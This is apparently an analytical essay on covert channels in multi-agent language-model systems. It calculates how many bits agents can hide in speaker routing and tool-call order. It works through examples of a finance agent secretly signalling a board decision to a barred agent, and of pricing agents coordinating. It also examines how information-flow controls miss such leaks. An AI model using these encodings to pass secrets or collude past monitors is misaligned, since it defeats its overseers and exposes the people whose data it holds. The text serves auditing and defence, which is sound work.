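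An agent that sees only its own calls learns little from each one. *Kaer* comes close to this design, giving each agent its instructions and the saved outputs of the earlier subtasks it depends on. Those outputs may still reveal which agent produced them, since a legal opinion, for example, probably came from the legal agent. An agent that has not been called also can't tell whether the orchestrator chose another agent or has not yet reached that step, until a deadline passes or a later call arrives.

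A tool server has a similarly narrow view, but it often belongs to another company. It is like the service's owner in Lampson's confinement problem, who must receive the bill. A server that offers several tools also sees which of them the model picked. Some providers may also learn about calls to their competitors' tools. Sneh and colleagues assume a marketplace that gives each provider a sample of users' requests and usage statistics, including how often agents call its tool relative to rival tools. These statistics hide the order of calls but would still show a lasting shift in the totals.

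Someone with the full log can compare hundreds of conversations and notice a pattern that is invisible in any one of them. This helps a monitor, but equally helps a receiver who can open the log. The log may also differ from what the agents saw. Mao and colleagues ran their tasks under three harnesses, the programs that connect an orchestrator to its subagents. The orchestrator saw a safer alternative to harmful advice in 65.6% of tasks under one harness and 20.0% under another, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. A log of which subagents ran would not show this difference.

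### One case from end to end

Suppose a company is thinking of buying one of its suppliers and uses several agents to prepare. Only the finance agent has information about whether the board has approved a bid. The legal agent, the market agent and the selector, which is a language model, don't have it. A booking agent arranges meetings through outside websites, so the company has forbidden the other agents to tell it about the board's decision. The booking agent can't read their messages and sees only who speaks, so that it can check the right calendars.

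The finance agent has to send one fact, whether the board has approved the bid. It ends its turn with a question about the contract if the board has approved and a question about prices if not. Both questions are reasonable at this stage. The selector gives a contract question to the legal agent 90% of the time and to the market agent otherwise. It gives a price question to the market agent only 60% of the time, because it tends to favour the legal agent.

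If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the booking agent can work out what the next name means:

P(approved | legal) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

P(approved | market) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The market agent's name is stronger evidence than the legal agent's, because the selector rarely chooses the market agent after a contract question. The booking agent would be right 75% of the time if it guessed "approved" after the legal agent and "not approved" after the market agent. The selector relays the fact without ever having access to it. A monitor who reads the messages sees a sensible question and a sensible choice of agent to answer it.

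The finance agent can't influence who speaks next if the developer has fixed the order of speakers or if its closing question doesn't affect the selector's choice. If the legal agent got the next turn 70% of the time after either question, the booking agent's estimate would stay at 50% after it saw the legal agent's name. If the question has a weaker effect on the selector's choice, each turn is a less reliable signal, but the finance agent can repeat it.

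The booking agent can't directly see which agent was chosen if it receives only its own assignments and no agent names. But if the legal agent's turn leads to a request for a meeting with lawyers, the booking agent can infer the choice from that request.

The choice disappears when the work leaves only one sensible next step. If the legal agent has asked the finance agent for a figure and is waiting to continue, a question about prices would look odd, and so would giving the market agent the next turn. The finance agent would have to wait until either question fits.

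The last condition is the shared convention, which tells the booking agent that the legal agent's name points to approval. The booking agent could also learn this without any arrangement if it had handled many earlier bids and later found out which ones the board had approved. In that case the leak would be a side channel, since the finance agent might ask about contracts after an approval simply because that is when contracts start to matter.

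## How many bits routing can carry and how many it takes to do harm

In the takeover example, one turn raised the booking agent's chance of guessing the board's decision from 50% to 75%. A longer conversation would give the finance agent more turns, and a larger group would give it more names to choose from. Capacity is the largest number of bits per decision that a sender can pass reliably, whatever code it shares with the receiver. An auditor can calculate it from the number of options, the rules that restrict them and how the selector usually chooses, before there is any evidence of signalling.

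### Free choices

If a sender can pick any of n agents and the receiver sees which one, each turn carries log₂ n bits, or 2.32 for five agents and 3.32 for ten. Doubling the number of agents adds one bit per turn, while doubling the number of turns doubles the total, so conversation length usually matters more than group size.

A fractional figure like 2.32 bits per turn is easier to understand over several turns. Choosing among five agents three times gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sequences, slightly fewer than the 128 that seven bits can distinguish, so three turns can carry about 6.97 bits, or 2.32 per turn.

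Round-robin and random selection carry no information, because no agent can influence them. AutoGen's default rule against the same agent speaking twice in a row leaves four options out of five, which lowers the limit from 2.32 bits to 2 per selection. The returns agent in Microsoft's online shop also has four options, so each of its choices can carry at most 2 bits.

The order of tool calls can be a free choice too. Suppose an agent has to ask five suppliers for a quote, and the order makes no difference to the task. It can start with any of the five, continue with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 5! = 120 orders:

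log₂ 5! = 2.322 + 2 + 1.585 + 1 + 0 ≈ 6.91 bits

When an agent encodes a message in the order in which it calls five suppliers, the last call adds no information because only one supplier is left. A monitor who checks only which calls the agent made, and with what arguments, finds the same five calls every time. The order of ten independent calls can carry up to 21.8 bits. If the agent needs one particular supplier's answer before it can ask another, that rules out half of the possible orders and reduces the capacity by exactly one bit.

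### Transition graphs

A transition graph complicates the count because the options at each turn depend on who spoke last. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) introduced the method for this case to calculate the capacity of a telegraph line. A telegraph operator sends dots, dashes, letter spaces and word spaces, but never two spaces in a row, because two letter spaces would look the same as a word space. The available symbols therefore depend on the previous one.

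Shannon's solution was to count whole sequences instead of single choices. If N(T) is the number of different signals that the rules allow in time T, the capacity is the rate at which the logarithm of that number grows:

C = lim (log₂ N(T)) / T, as T becomes very large

For the telegraph this comes to 0.539 bits per unit of time, where a dot lasts two units and a dash four.

The same count works for AG2's five-agent example, with turns in place of time. Only the Engineer and the Critic have two possible successors there. After an Engineer's turn, the conversation can return to the Engineer by three routes. It takes two turns through the Critic, two through the Executor, and three through the Critic and then the Planner. If N(t) is the number of possible orders for the t turns after an Engineer's turn, then

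N(t) = 2N(t − 2) + N(t − 3)

The numbers start 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. In the long run each further turn multiplies them by some factor x. Putting xᵗ in place of N(t) and dividing by xᵗ⁻³ gives

x³ = 2x + 1

The only positive solution is x ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.694 bits per turn.

For a larger graph nobody would list the routes by hand. An auditor can instead write down a matrix, with a 1 wherever one agent may follow another and a 0 elsewhere:

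| Last speaker | User | Planner | Engineer | Critic | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which any numerical software can compute. Shannon's theorem uses a more general equation because his symbols take different lengths of time. Cook points out the eigenvalue problem behind that equation in *Channel capacity of a telegraph*. When every turn counts as one unit of time, Shannon's equation reduces to the ordinary eigenvalue equation for the matrix.

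Over the 25 rounds that AG2 allows in the example, 0.694 bits per turn adds up to about 17 bits, compared with about 58 for a free choice among five agents. The 17-bit estimate is slightly high because User, Planner and Engineer always take the first three turns. That leaves 22 turns and 46,368 possible orders, or 15.5 bits.

A chat as long as AG2's published run has only 6,765 possible speaker orders, or 12.7 bits. Counting one bit for each time the graph allowed two next speakers would give 15 bits, which is too high. The published run often went through the Critic, who has two possible successors, while a run that goes through the Executor more often has fewer choices. For the same reason, a sender that chose by fair coin toss would send only 0.667 bits per turn. To reach 0.694, it would have to pick the Critic over the Executor about 62% of the time.

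Removing a single connection can greatly reduce capacity. Without the connection from the Critic to the Planner, the Engineer would speak every second turn and be the only agent able to choose who speaks next, so the capacity would fall to 0.5 bits per turn.

The graph sets an upper limit on how many bits routing can carry, and other rules may reduce that number considerably. In AG2's task, the multiples of three and five determine every speaker. If the agents count correctly, a monitor who does the same arithmetic can predict the whole order, and any signal would show up as a mistake. Agents could send the 0.694 bits only in a system that had the same graph but let them choose the next speaker by judgment.

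### Selectors that make mistakes

So far the sender has always got the speaker it wanted. A participant in a group chat can only try to steer the selector, and it will sometimes fail. Suppose the selector picks the intended agent with probability 1 − e and otherwise picks one of the others, each equally often. The capacity is then

C = log₂ n − h(e) − e log₂(n − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the steering worked. The last term is the uncertainty about which other agent got the turn when it did not. Both are lost to the receiver, who sees only the result.

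With five agents and a failure rate of 20%, h(0.2) is 0.722 and the last term is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so routing can carry 2.322 − 0.722 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits per turn.

| Share of turns in which steering fails | Capacity with five agents (bits per turn) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.32 |
| 5% | 1.94 |
| 10% | 1.65 |
| 20% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0 |

Capacity falls fastest at low failure rates. A 5% failure rate removes a sixth of it, because the receiver can no longer be sure that any name it sees is the one the sender intended. If the selector fails to follow the sender half the time, about a third of a bit remains. Capacity reaches zero only at a failure rate of 80%, where each of the five agents gets the turn one time in five whatever the sender wants.

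Real selectors rarely treat all agents alike. The one in the takeover example picked the legal agent 90% of the time after a contract question and 40% of the time after a price question. If both answers are equally likely, the legal agent speaks 65% of the time overall, and the mutual information is

h(0.65) − ½ [h(0.1) + h(0.4)] = 0.934 − 0.720 ≈ 0.21 bits per turn

Choosing the two questions in slightly different proportions would barely improve on this. At 0.21 bits per turn, a long message would need nearly five turns per bit.

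Repetition is enough to convey a single yes-or-no fact through routing. If the finance agent asked the same kind of question five times, and the booking agent guessed "approved" when the legal agent got at least four of the turns, the guess would be right 92% of the time. With ten questions and a cut-off of seven turns, it would be right 97% of the time. These figures assume that the selector makes each choice independently. If it gave the legal agent every turn during a contract phase, for example, later turns would add little information to the first.

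### Partial views and normal habits

A receiver that learns only whether it was called has two possible observations per turn, so it gets at most 1 bit per turn, however many agents there are. It reaches this only if the sender calls it half of the time. An agent called on average once every five turns receives at most h(0.2) = 0.72 bits per turn, and one called once every twenty turns at most 0.29. The receiver must also know when a turn has passed without it, or it can't distinguish not being called from a delay.

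Usually the sender can't change an agent's share of the turns much, because a monitor might notice. The entropy of the cover distribution is then the ceiling. Take a selector that normally gives 85% of the turns to one agent and 5% to each of three others:

0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.85 bits per turn

A free choice among four agents would carry 2 bits, so the need to look normal removes more than half of the capacity.

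Matching each agent's share of turns may not be enough to look normal, though. When Shannon drew letters independently, each as often as English uses it, he got strings such as "OCRO HLI RGWR", which plainly aren't English. The results looked more natural once he chose each letter to suit the one before. Similarly, a coder and a tester who always alternate each have half the turns. Routing between them could carry one bit per turn past a monitor who checks only their shares, but none past a monitor who knows that they alternate.

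Routing can therefore carry at most the entropy that remains in the routing choices after the monitor has accounted for everything it knows, including the previous speaker and the content of the last message. A monitor that understands the task leaves less room for hidden messages than one that only counts how often each agent is chosen. Published methods can hide a message without changing the normal pattern at all, but Schroeder de Witt notes that the most secure ones need a receiver that can model the sender's choices at least in part.

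These limits apply together, so the channel's capacity cannot exceed the lowest one. A selector that normally gives one agent 85% of the turns and does not respond to a fifth of the steering will carry less than 0.85 bits.

### When several options are acceptable

Most monitors lack enough information about the normal pattern to use it, so they can check only whether a decision was acceptable. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) addresses this case. It proposes a checkpoint that admits only messages in an approved form, and estimates what such a checkpoint can't stop.

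In a system without the checkpoint, a sender can hide bits in the choice between equivalent names for a tool, the order of the fields in a message, and the choice between plans that would each do the job. Forcing every message into one standard form largely removes the first two. The choice between plans remains, because standardizing how a message is written doesn't change which action it requests. If M acceptable options remain open at a turn, about log₂ M bits survive, according to Tailor. A coordinator that could reasonably send a draft to any of three reviewers can therefore still hide about 1.58 bits in that choice.

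Tailor states this as a lower bound, and it needs careful reading. The theorem assumes that the sender encodes M equally likely states and that the receiver makes almost no errors. But M equally likely states contain log₂ M bits to begin with, so the choice can't reveal more than that. It reveals exactly log₂ M if the receiver makes no errors, and slightly less otherwise. With an error rate e, the correct statement is

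log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1) ≤ I ≤ log₂ M

The left-hand side is again the formula for an unreliable selector. With four options and errors in 1% of cases, between 1.90 and 2 bits get through. The paper's appendix contains a proof of its upper bound on total leakage, but the paper has no proof of this result. The corrected version does follow from standard information theory.

The estimate also assumes that the monitor doesn't track how often each agent is chosen. If all four agents in the earlier example are acceptable at every turn, Tailor's figure is 2 bits per turn, but it falls to 0.85 bits if the monitor knows that one of them normally gets 85% of the turns. The number of bits a sender can use therefore depends on what the monitor compares the routing with.

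Tailor's experiments only loosely fit the idea that more valid choices let an agent convey more hidden information. With small open models, a trained decoder beat the best blind guess about a hidden state by 35 percentage points in planning and negotiation tasks, and by only 2 points in summarisation. Tailor attributes this to the larger number of valid choices in planning. But the decoder's advantage was only 13 points in tool use, which Tailor also counts among the tasks with many choices. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of choices.

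The number of acceptable options usually changes from turn to turn. If the work dictates the next step nine times in ten and leaves two options the tenth time, routing can carry an average of 0.1 bits per turn. An auditor can add up the limits for each turn. Another of Tailor's theorems shows that if each limit covers what a turn reveals beyond the earlier turns, the whole conversation reveals at most the sum of the limits, even if the sender adapts to everything it has seen so far.

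### Comparison with the Orange Book

Designers of secure operating systems had to decide how fast a covert channel could be before they had to act. The US Defense Department gave figures in the Orange Book, its 1980s criteria for trusted computer systems. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers a bandwidth below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

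Comparison with routing requires converting bits per turn to bits per second. The last column of the table assumes one turn every ten seconds.

| Routing | Bits per turn | Bits in 25 turns | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin or random selection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice among five agents | 2.32 | 58 | 0.23 |
| Five agents, none twice in a row | 2 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Free choice among five, steering fails 20% of the time | 1.20 | 30 | 0.12 |
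| Receiver sees only whether it was called | at most 1 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Four agents with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5% | 0.85 | 21 | 0.085 |
| AG2's five-agent graph | 0.694 | 17 | 0.069 |
| The finance agent's questions | 0.21 | 5 | 0.021 |

No row comes near 1 bit per second. At this speed, a sender would need a free choice among more than 1,024 options to exceed that rate. Any free choice among three or more agents exceeds the much lower threshold for auditing. These channels are slow compared with those in operating systems. Gligor's guide to covert channel analysis puts one common channel, which uses the numbers a system assigns to new programs, at 10 to 500 bits per second.

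The ten seconds per turn is an assumption, and faster agents would carry more bits per second. At one turn per second, AG2's graph would reach 0.69 bits per second. Many systems also run conversations in parallel. Two copies of the five-agent chat together exceed the audit threshold, and fifteen exceed 1 bit per second. Gligor recommends taking such combinations into account, although the Orange Book doesn't require it.

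Gligor also doubts the thresholds themselves, which are "not justified based on any specific policy". The acceptable rate depends on the secret. In one of the guide's examples, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour working session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than eleven minutes and stays useful to a thief for most of the session. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before the last bit leaks. Free choices among five agents could carry such a key in 28 turns, or under five minutes at ten seconds a turn. AG2's graph would need about 92 turns, or about 15 minutes, even though its rate is below the Orange Book's threshold for auditing.

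### One damaging bit

Many damaging facts take far fewer bits to leak than a key. A yes or no is enough to reveal whether the board has approved a bid, whether a patient has a certain diagnosis, or whether a borrower is likely to default. Schroeder de Witt bases what he calls the strategic confinement problem on such facts.

Schroeder de Witt returns to Lampson's example of a service that can leak a customer's data to its owner through the bill. An auditor who can't close the channel can still estimate how many bits each bill can carry and multiply by the number of bills to get the most the owner can learn. This also limits the harm, as people often assume, only if the service doesn't use its few bits to send the most damaging part of the data. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a customer's credit score to any other fragment of the record, but a strategic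 agent can work out which fact would do the most harm and send only that.

The receiving agent has to know which fact the signal is about, and explaining this in full would take many times more bits than the channel can carry. But if both agents know roughly the same things about the world, the most important fact may be a focal point, a subject both would choose without communicating. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which can be as short as one bit.

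A signal can do harm without disclosing a secret. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents both know they could charge a high price together or compete at a low one. They can use one bit to coordinate on which price to choose today. Game theorists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s, when Robert Aumann described how players can coordinate by following recommendations from a mediator. Schroeder de Witt is concerned that a limit on capacity doesn't rule out a signal this small.

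Even when the subject of a routing message is obvious, the receiver must also know what the choice of each agent means. If the booking agent thought a turn for the legal agent was equally likely to mean approval or rejection, it would learn nothing about the board's decision, even from a hundred turns that all went to the legal agent. The legal agent's connection with contracts at least suggests approval. Two interchangeable reviewers would give no such hint, so the agents would need an agreement or some earlier experience with each other.

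How well agents do this without an agreement is uncertain. Schroeder de Witt's paper is an argument and contains no experiment, but it cites several studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, which makes his assumption plausible. He adds that preliminary work suggests success depends on shared material, repeated interaction and common knowledge.

He partly accepts the objection that all this is only data compression with general knowledge as the codebook, since Lampson's problem already allowed for any code. But he is concerned that the agents choose what to keep according to the damage it will do. He also acknowledges that researchers on quantitative information flow, who calculate how much programs leak, have long measured leaks by their value to an attacker as well as by their number of bits. In their models, however, the analyst decides in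 advance what is valuable, while strategic agents can decide this for themselves.

The contrast with ordinary programs is less sharp than Schroeder de Witt makes it. A hostile programmer could have written Lampson's service to leak only the credit score, and Gligor assumes in the example that the attacker will target the key. Language-model agents can also pick the target during the job, from data that no programmer has seen. An auditor therefore can't find the target by inspecting the code and has to assume that it is the most damaging one available.

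### When a capacity limit still limits harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- Sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

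A routing function written in ordinary code can meet the condition about the sender only if no strategic agent can steer it, and in AG2's example the engineer agent can. The condition about shared knowledge is hard to establish when both agents run on the same model and have read the same conversation. An auditor can at least calculate the remaining comparison, between capacity and entropy.

The relevant capacity is the total over all the turns in which the secret matters. Suppose the board's decision stays sensitive for eight hours and the agents take a turn every ten seconds, which makes 2,880 turns. To keep the total below one bit, each turn must carry less than 0.00035 bits, about a two-thousandth of what AG2's graph allows. With two possible speakers, the selector could then follow the sender's choice at most 51.1% of the time. The limit is lower still for a rare fact, such as a diagnosis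 that applies to one patient in a hundred, which has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

A leak can be harmful even when its total is below the entropy. The finance agent's single turn carried 0.21 bits about a one-bit fact, and the booking agent went from guessing to being right three times in four. With a total of 0.01 bits, a receiver can still be right 56% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, which is the better guide, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. He concludes that for a strategic sender, this amounts to removing the channel and not just reducing it.

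He expects more capable models to make the problem worse. Better monitors can interpret messages more accurately and reduce the channel's capacity further, but more capable agents also get better at choosing what to send through what remains. This prediction depends on how little capacity a monitor can leave.

The classical reasoning still works where the harm is spread over many bits. Gligor's guide also gives the example of a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits, where no single image matters much. By the guide's reasoning, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would be tolerable there, because an hour of leaking would expose less than 0.2% of the images and an audit would very probably catch it. Leaking a single image through AG2's graph, at one turn every ten seconds, would take almost a year.

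In the same system, the source of the images may also be secret. Gligor notes that it may have a higher classification than the images themselves, and suggests processing that information separately with trusted software. If the source is one of eight satellites, identifying it takes three bits. In AG2's graph, the four turns after an Engineer's turn have exactly eight possible orders, which is enough to identify the satellite.

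## Why tracking the data does not track the choice of path

Limiting a channel's capacity offers little protection when the secret is a single yes or no. Another approach, which security researchers call information-flow control, is to track the secret itself. The system labels each piece of data with who may read it and blocks any step that would pass the data to someone else. Several groups have recently built this into language-model agents. It can stop an agent from copying a secret into the wrong message, but it does much less to stop an agent from revealing the secret by acting on it where others can see.

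### Labels and checks

Information-flow control attaches labels to data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the system can trust it. When a program combines data, the result gets the join of their labels, the least strict label that keeps all of their restrictions. If a doctor and a nurse may read one document, and the nurse and an insurer may read another, only the nurse may read a summary of both. Text that draws on both a trusted database and an untrusted web page is labeled untrusted.

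Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply these rules to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, is a planner, which is the part of an agent's software that sends the conversation to the model and runs the tools the model requests. FIDES labels the model's answer with the join of the labels on everything the model read, because it is hard to tell which parts of the conversation influenced the answer.

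Before each tool call, a policy engine written in ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. Data may leave through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

The checks work well against planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, such instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent using GPT-4o and never against an agent with policy checks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is now part of Agent Framework. But AgentDojo measures how often planted text makes an agent do something harmful, not what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of tools.

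### A file, a handoff and an observer

Suppose a clinic's intake assistant reads each patient's file and passes the case to a specialist agent. The intake assistant and the specialists are allowed to read the file. The reception agent is not, but it can see which agent is working so that it can book the right room.

1. The assistant opens the file. Everything its model writes from now on has the file's label.
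2. The file mentions a tumour, so the assistant calls the tool that hands the case to the oncology agent, with the file attached.
3. The policy engine compares the file's permitted readers with the recipients of the call. The only recipient is the oncology agent, which may read the file, so the call goes ahead.
4. The reception agent sees the oncology agent start work.

The policy engine worked correctly, and no text from the file reached reception. The reception agent can still infer that the patient probably has cancer, because the assistant chose oncology over the other specialists and no rule covers who may see that choice. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) counts actions and omissions as disclosures because an agent can reveal a fact without stating it.

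FIDES comes close to having the missing rule. Its formal model labels the choice of tool in each call as well as each argument. The rule on consequential actions uses both kinds of label, so an untrusted web page can't decide which tool makes a payment. But the confidentiality rule uses only the labels on the arguments. A stricter rule would also check the label on the choice against everyone who can see that the call took place. In the clinic, it would block the handoff until the developer hid it from reception.

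### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data to a public place. To define it, they take the steps that one run carried out and treat them as a function g, which turns the stored data before the run into the stored data after it. They then apply the same steps to different data. If d₁ and d₂ have the same public parts, written d₁ =ʟ d₂, the public parts must still match afterwards, whatever the secrets were:

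if d₁ =ʟ d₂, then g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

In the clinic, the public data include a list of the agents that have worked on the case. Let d₁ contain a file that mentions a tumour and d₂ one that mentions a broken wrist. The run on d₁ adds "oncology" to the list. Repeating the same step on d₂ also adds "oncology", because the step just adds that name. The lists match, so the handoff satisfies explicit secrecy.

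Non-interference is stronger than explicit secrecy because it requires the public results to match even when the system runs afresh on each set of data and can take a different path. On d₂ the assistant would call the orthopaedics agent, so the lists would differ and the handoff would violate non-interference. Where non-interference holds, the mutual information between the secret and the public routing is zero, whereas explicit secrecy sets no limit on it.

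According to Costa and colleagues, an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions, such as the order of the calls. However, the definition does not limit how much the adversary can infer.

They consider non-interference too restrictive for agents. Enforcing it would essentially mean that once any tool may have read secret data, the agent can no longer call a tool that may write public data. An analyst can often see from an ordinary program's code that a later step doesn't depend on the secret, but any later choice by a language model might depend on it. After opening one patient's file, the intake assistant could no longer order printer paper from a public website, even if it orders the same paper every Monday.

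Costa and colleagues point out that phones and web browsers have long relied on the weaker property. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, also settles for it, calling full tracking of implicit flows impractical because the model's reasoning is opaque. Chinaei also warns that a refused call can reveal information, such as the existence of a protected record. Relying on the weaker property is more reasonable for protecting the contents of a mailbox, which would take thousands of handoffs to leak, than for protecting a diagnosis, which may take only one.

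### When the route can be fixed in advance

The restriction would matter much less if the agent chose its route before opening the file, but only some tasks allow this. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, but creating a calendar entry only if one of those emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the emails before it can choose the next call.

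Even a summarising task can be data-independent, because the model that reads the emails need not be the one that chooses the tools. FIDES can store the emails in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. A second, isolated model with no tools writes the summary into another variable. The planning model sends the summary on without seeing it or the emails, so its choices can't depend on the text of either.

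The clinic could handle the instruction "send every new file to oncology and cardiology for review" in this way, but not "send every new file to the right specialist", because the right specialist depends on the diagnosis. If reception can see which specialist starts work, doing this task correctly reveals something about the file.

In AgentDojo, 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, so how often a developer can fix the route varies greatly with the kind of work. Hiding data in variables can also reduce the need for human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents asked for approval only when a call failed a policy check. A basic agent needed approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents with information-flow control, including FIDES, though both kinds completed tasks at the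 same rate.

A data-independent task can still allow a covert channel, because the definition requires only that a fixed plan exists, not that the agent follows it. An agent that needs quotes from five suppliers could always call them in alphabetical order, but if it already knows a secret and may choose the order itself, it can encode a message in that order.

### Yes or no, a name from a list, or free text

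For data-dependent tasks, FIDES can let the planning model learn a small part of the hidden data. An isolated model reads the data and answers in a prescribed form, and the planning model then sees the answer. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text, which has no fixed limit. The answer's label includes its form, so a policy can treat a yes or no from a secret file differently from a paragraph drawn from the same file.

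A selector that returns one of five names from a fixed list conveys at most 2.32 bits per answer. If it also wrote a reason, its output would be free text and could convey more. AG2 Classic's prompt tells the selector to return only a role, but the model may not follow that instruction. Constrained decoding, which FIDES uses for its prescribed forms, prevents the model from returning anything except a name on the list.

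Limiting the form of an answer protects integrity better than it protects secrecy. A yes or no cannot carry a planted instruction, so Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email decide whether the agent creates a meeting. But a yes or no can reveal a diagnosis, so a policy that released every short answer from a confidential file would let through the small, damaging facts that concern Schroeder de Witt.

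Labels also don't show how much a series of short answers reveals. In a lattice, the join of two identical labels is the same label, so ten yes-or-no answers about a file have the same label as one, although together they can reveal ten bits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this problem in a version of FIDES for agents that operate a computer's screen. The planner may check yes-or-no values about the hidden screen, and with unlimited checks it could eventually learn everything on it, so the design limits the number of steps and calls. A policy for a selector would likewise need a running total of bits in addition to the label.

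The published evaluation of FIDES doesn't show how well these prescribed forms work in practice. Costa and colleagues left them out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

### Plans with labelled branches

In a plan-first design, the model writes the complete plan before any tool runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a small language for these plans, with steps for calling tools, branching and looping. The model writes one plan per request, and ordinary code follows it without adding, removing or reordering steps. A decision the model would otherwise make internally becomes a visible branch in the plan, which software can check before anything runs.

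To check branches, SPA uses a program-counter label, which records what the decision to reach a step depended on. Suppose the clinic's plan has an isolated model extract the specialty from the file. If the answer is "oncology", the plan calls the oncology agent; otherwise, it calls orthopaedics. The condition depends on the file, so both calls get the file's label, even if they have no arguments:

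label of a step = label of its arguments ⊔ label of the condition

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. If the called tool may receive only public data, SPA rejects the plan before it starts. SPA treats loops the same way, giving every step inside a loop the label of the data the loop runs over.

Whether this protects the patient depends on the developer's policy. SPA compares the label on a step with what the tool may receive. The oncology agent may receive the file, so the plan passes, and reception still sees which agent starts work. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat the handoff as public because reception can see it. SPA would then reject the plan.

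CaMeL, a design from 2025, also fixes the plan in advance. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a trusted model turns the user's request into code, and a separate model reads what the tools return. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks these records. But writing the code in advance doesn't determine which branch will run or how often a loop will repeat. If a program books one test at an outside laboratory for each suspicious finding in a file, the laboratory can learn the number of findings by counting the bookings, even if they all look the same. Checking only the arguments would miss this, but labeling the loop, as SPA does, can catch it.

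Labelling branches also misses leaks from tool failures, because SPA ends the whole run when a tool fails. If a tool in a secret branch fails, a public step later in the plan never happens, and its absence reveals something about the file. That step has no secret label because it comes after the branch.

Strict label checks also cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to integrity checks, since many ordinary tasks use untrusted tool results in actions that require trusted data. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many tasks would fail if the checks protected only the secrecy of the routing.

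### Whether the call would have happened anyway

When a model decides step by step, there is no branch in the code to label. An auditor can instead check after a run whether a call would still have happened without a particular source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for implicit control influence, its term for cases where a source changes whether or how an agent calls a tool but none of the source's content appears in the call.

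The program NeuroTaint analyzes logs after the run. It first searches the call's arguments for content from the source, even if reworded. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that a search found nothing, and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. In the clinic example, the source is the patient's file and the call is the handoff to oncology. Without the file, the assistant would have no reason to choose oncology, so the test should flag the handoff.

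Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive tool call.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit flows found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| False alarms, out of 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |

FIDES flagged 53% of the scenarios without a flow but only 43% of those with an implicit flow, so its 17 correct answers aren't evidence that it can recognise implicit flows. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Costa and colleagues built FIDES to block forbidden flows during a run, not to find them in a log. Cai and colleagues also wrote the benchmark themselves. The implicit flows they describe involve untrusted content that redirects an agent, so NeuroTaint's success rate may differ for secrets revealed by a handoff.

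NeuroTaint's judge only predicts what the agent would have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues for changing a step and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes. It cites a benchmark of agent failures on which the best method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. That result doesn't contradict NeuroTaint's, because picking one step out of a long run is harder than judging a single call. Rerunning gives more direct evidence, but the model's choice may vary between runs, so an auditor would need several runs with the source and several without it.

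Removing one source at a time can also miss a dependence. If the patient's file and a referral letter both mention the tumour, the assistant would still choose oncology with either one removed. Each test would suggest that the removed source made no difference, although the two documents together determined the choice.

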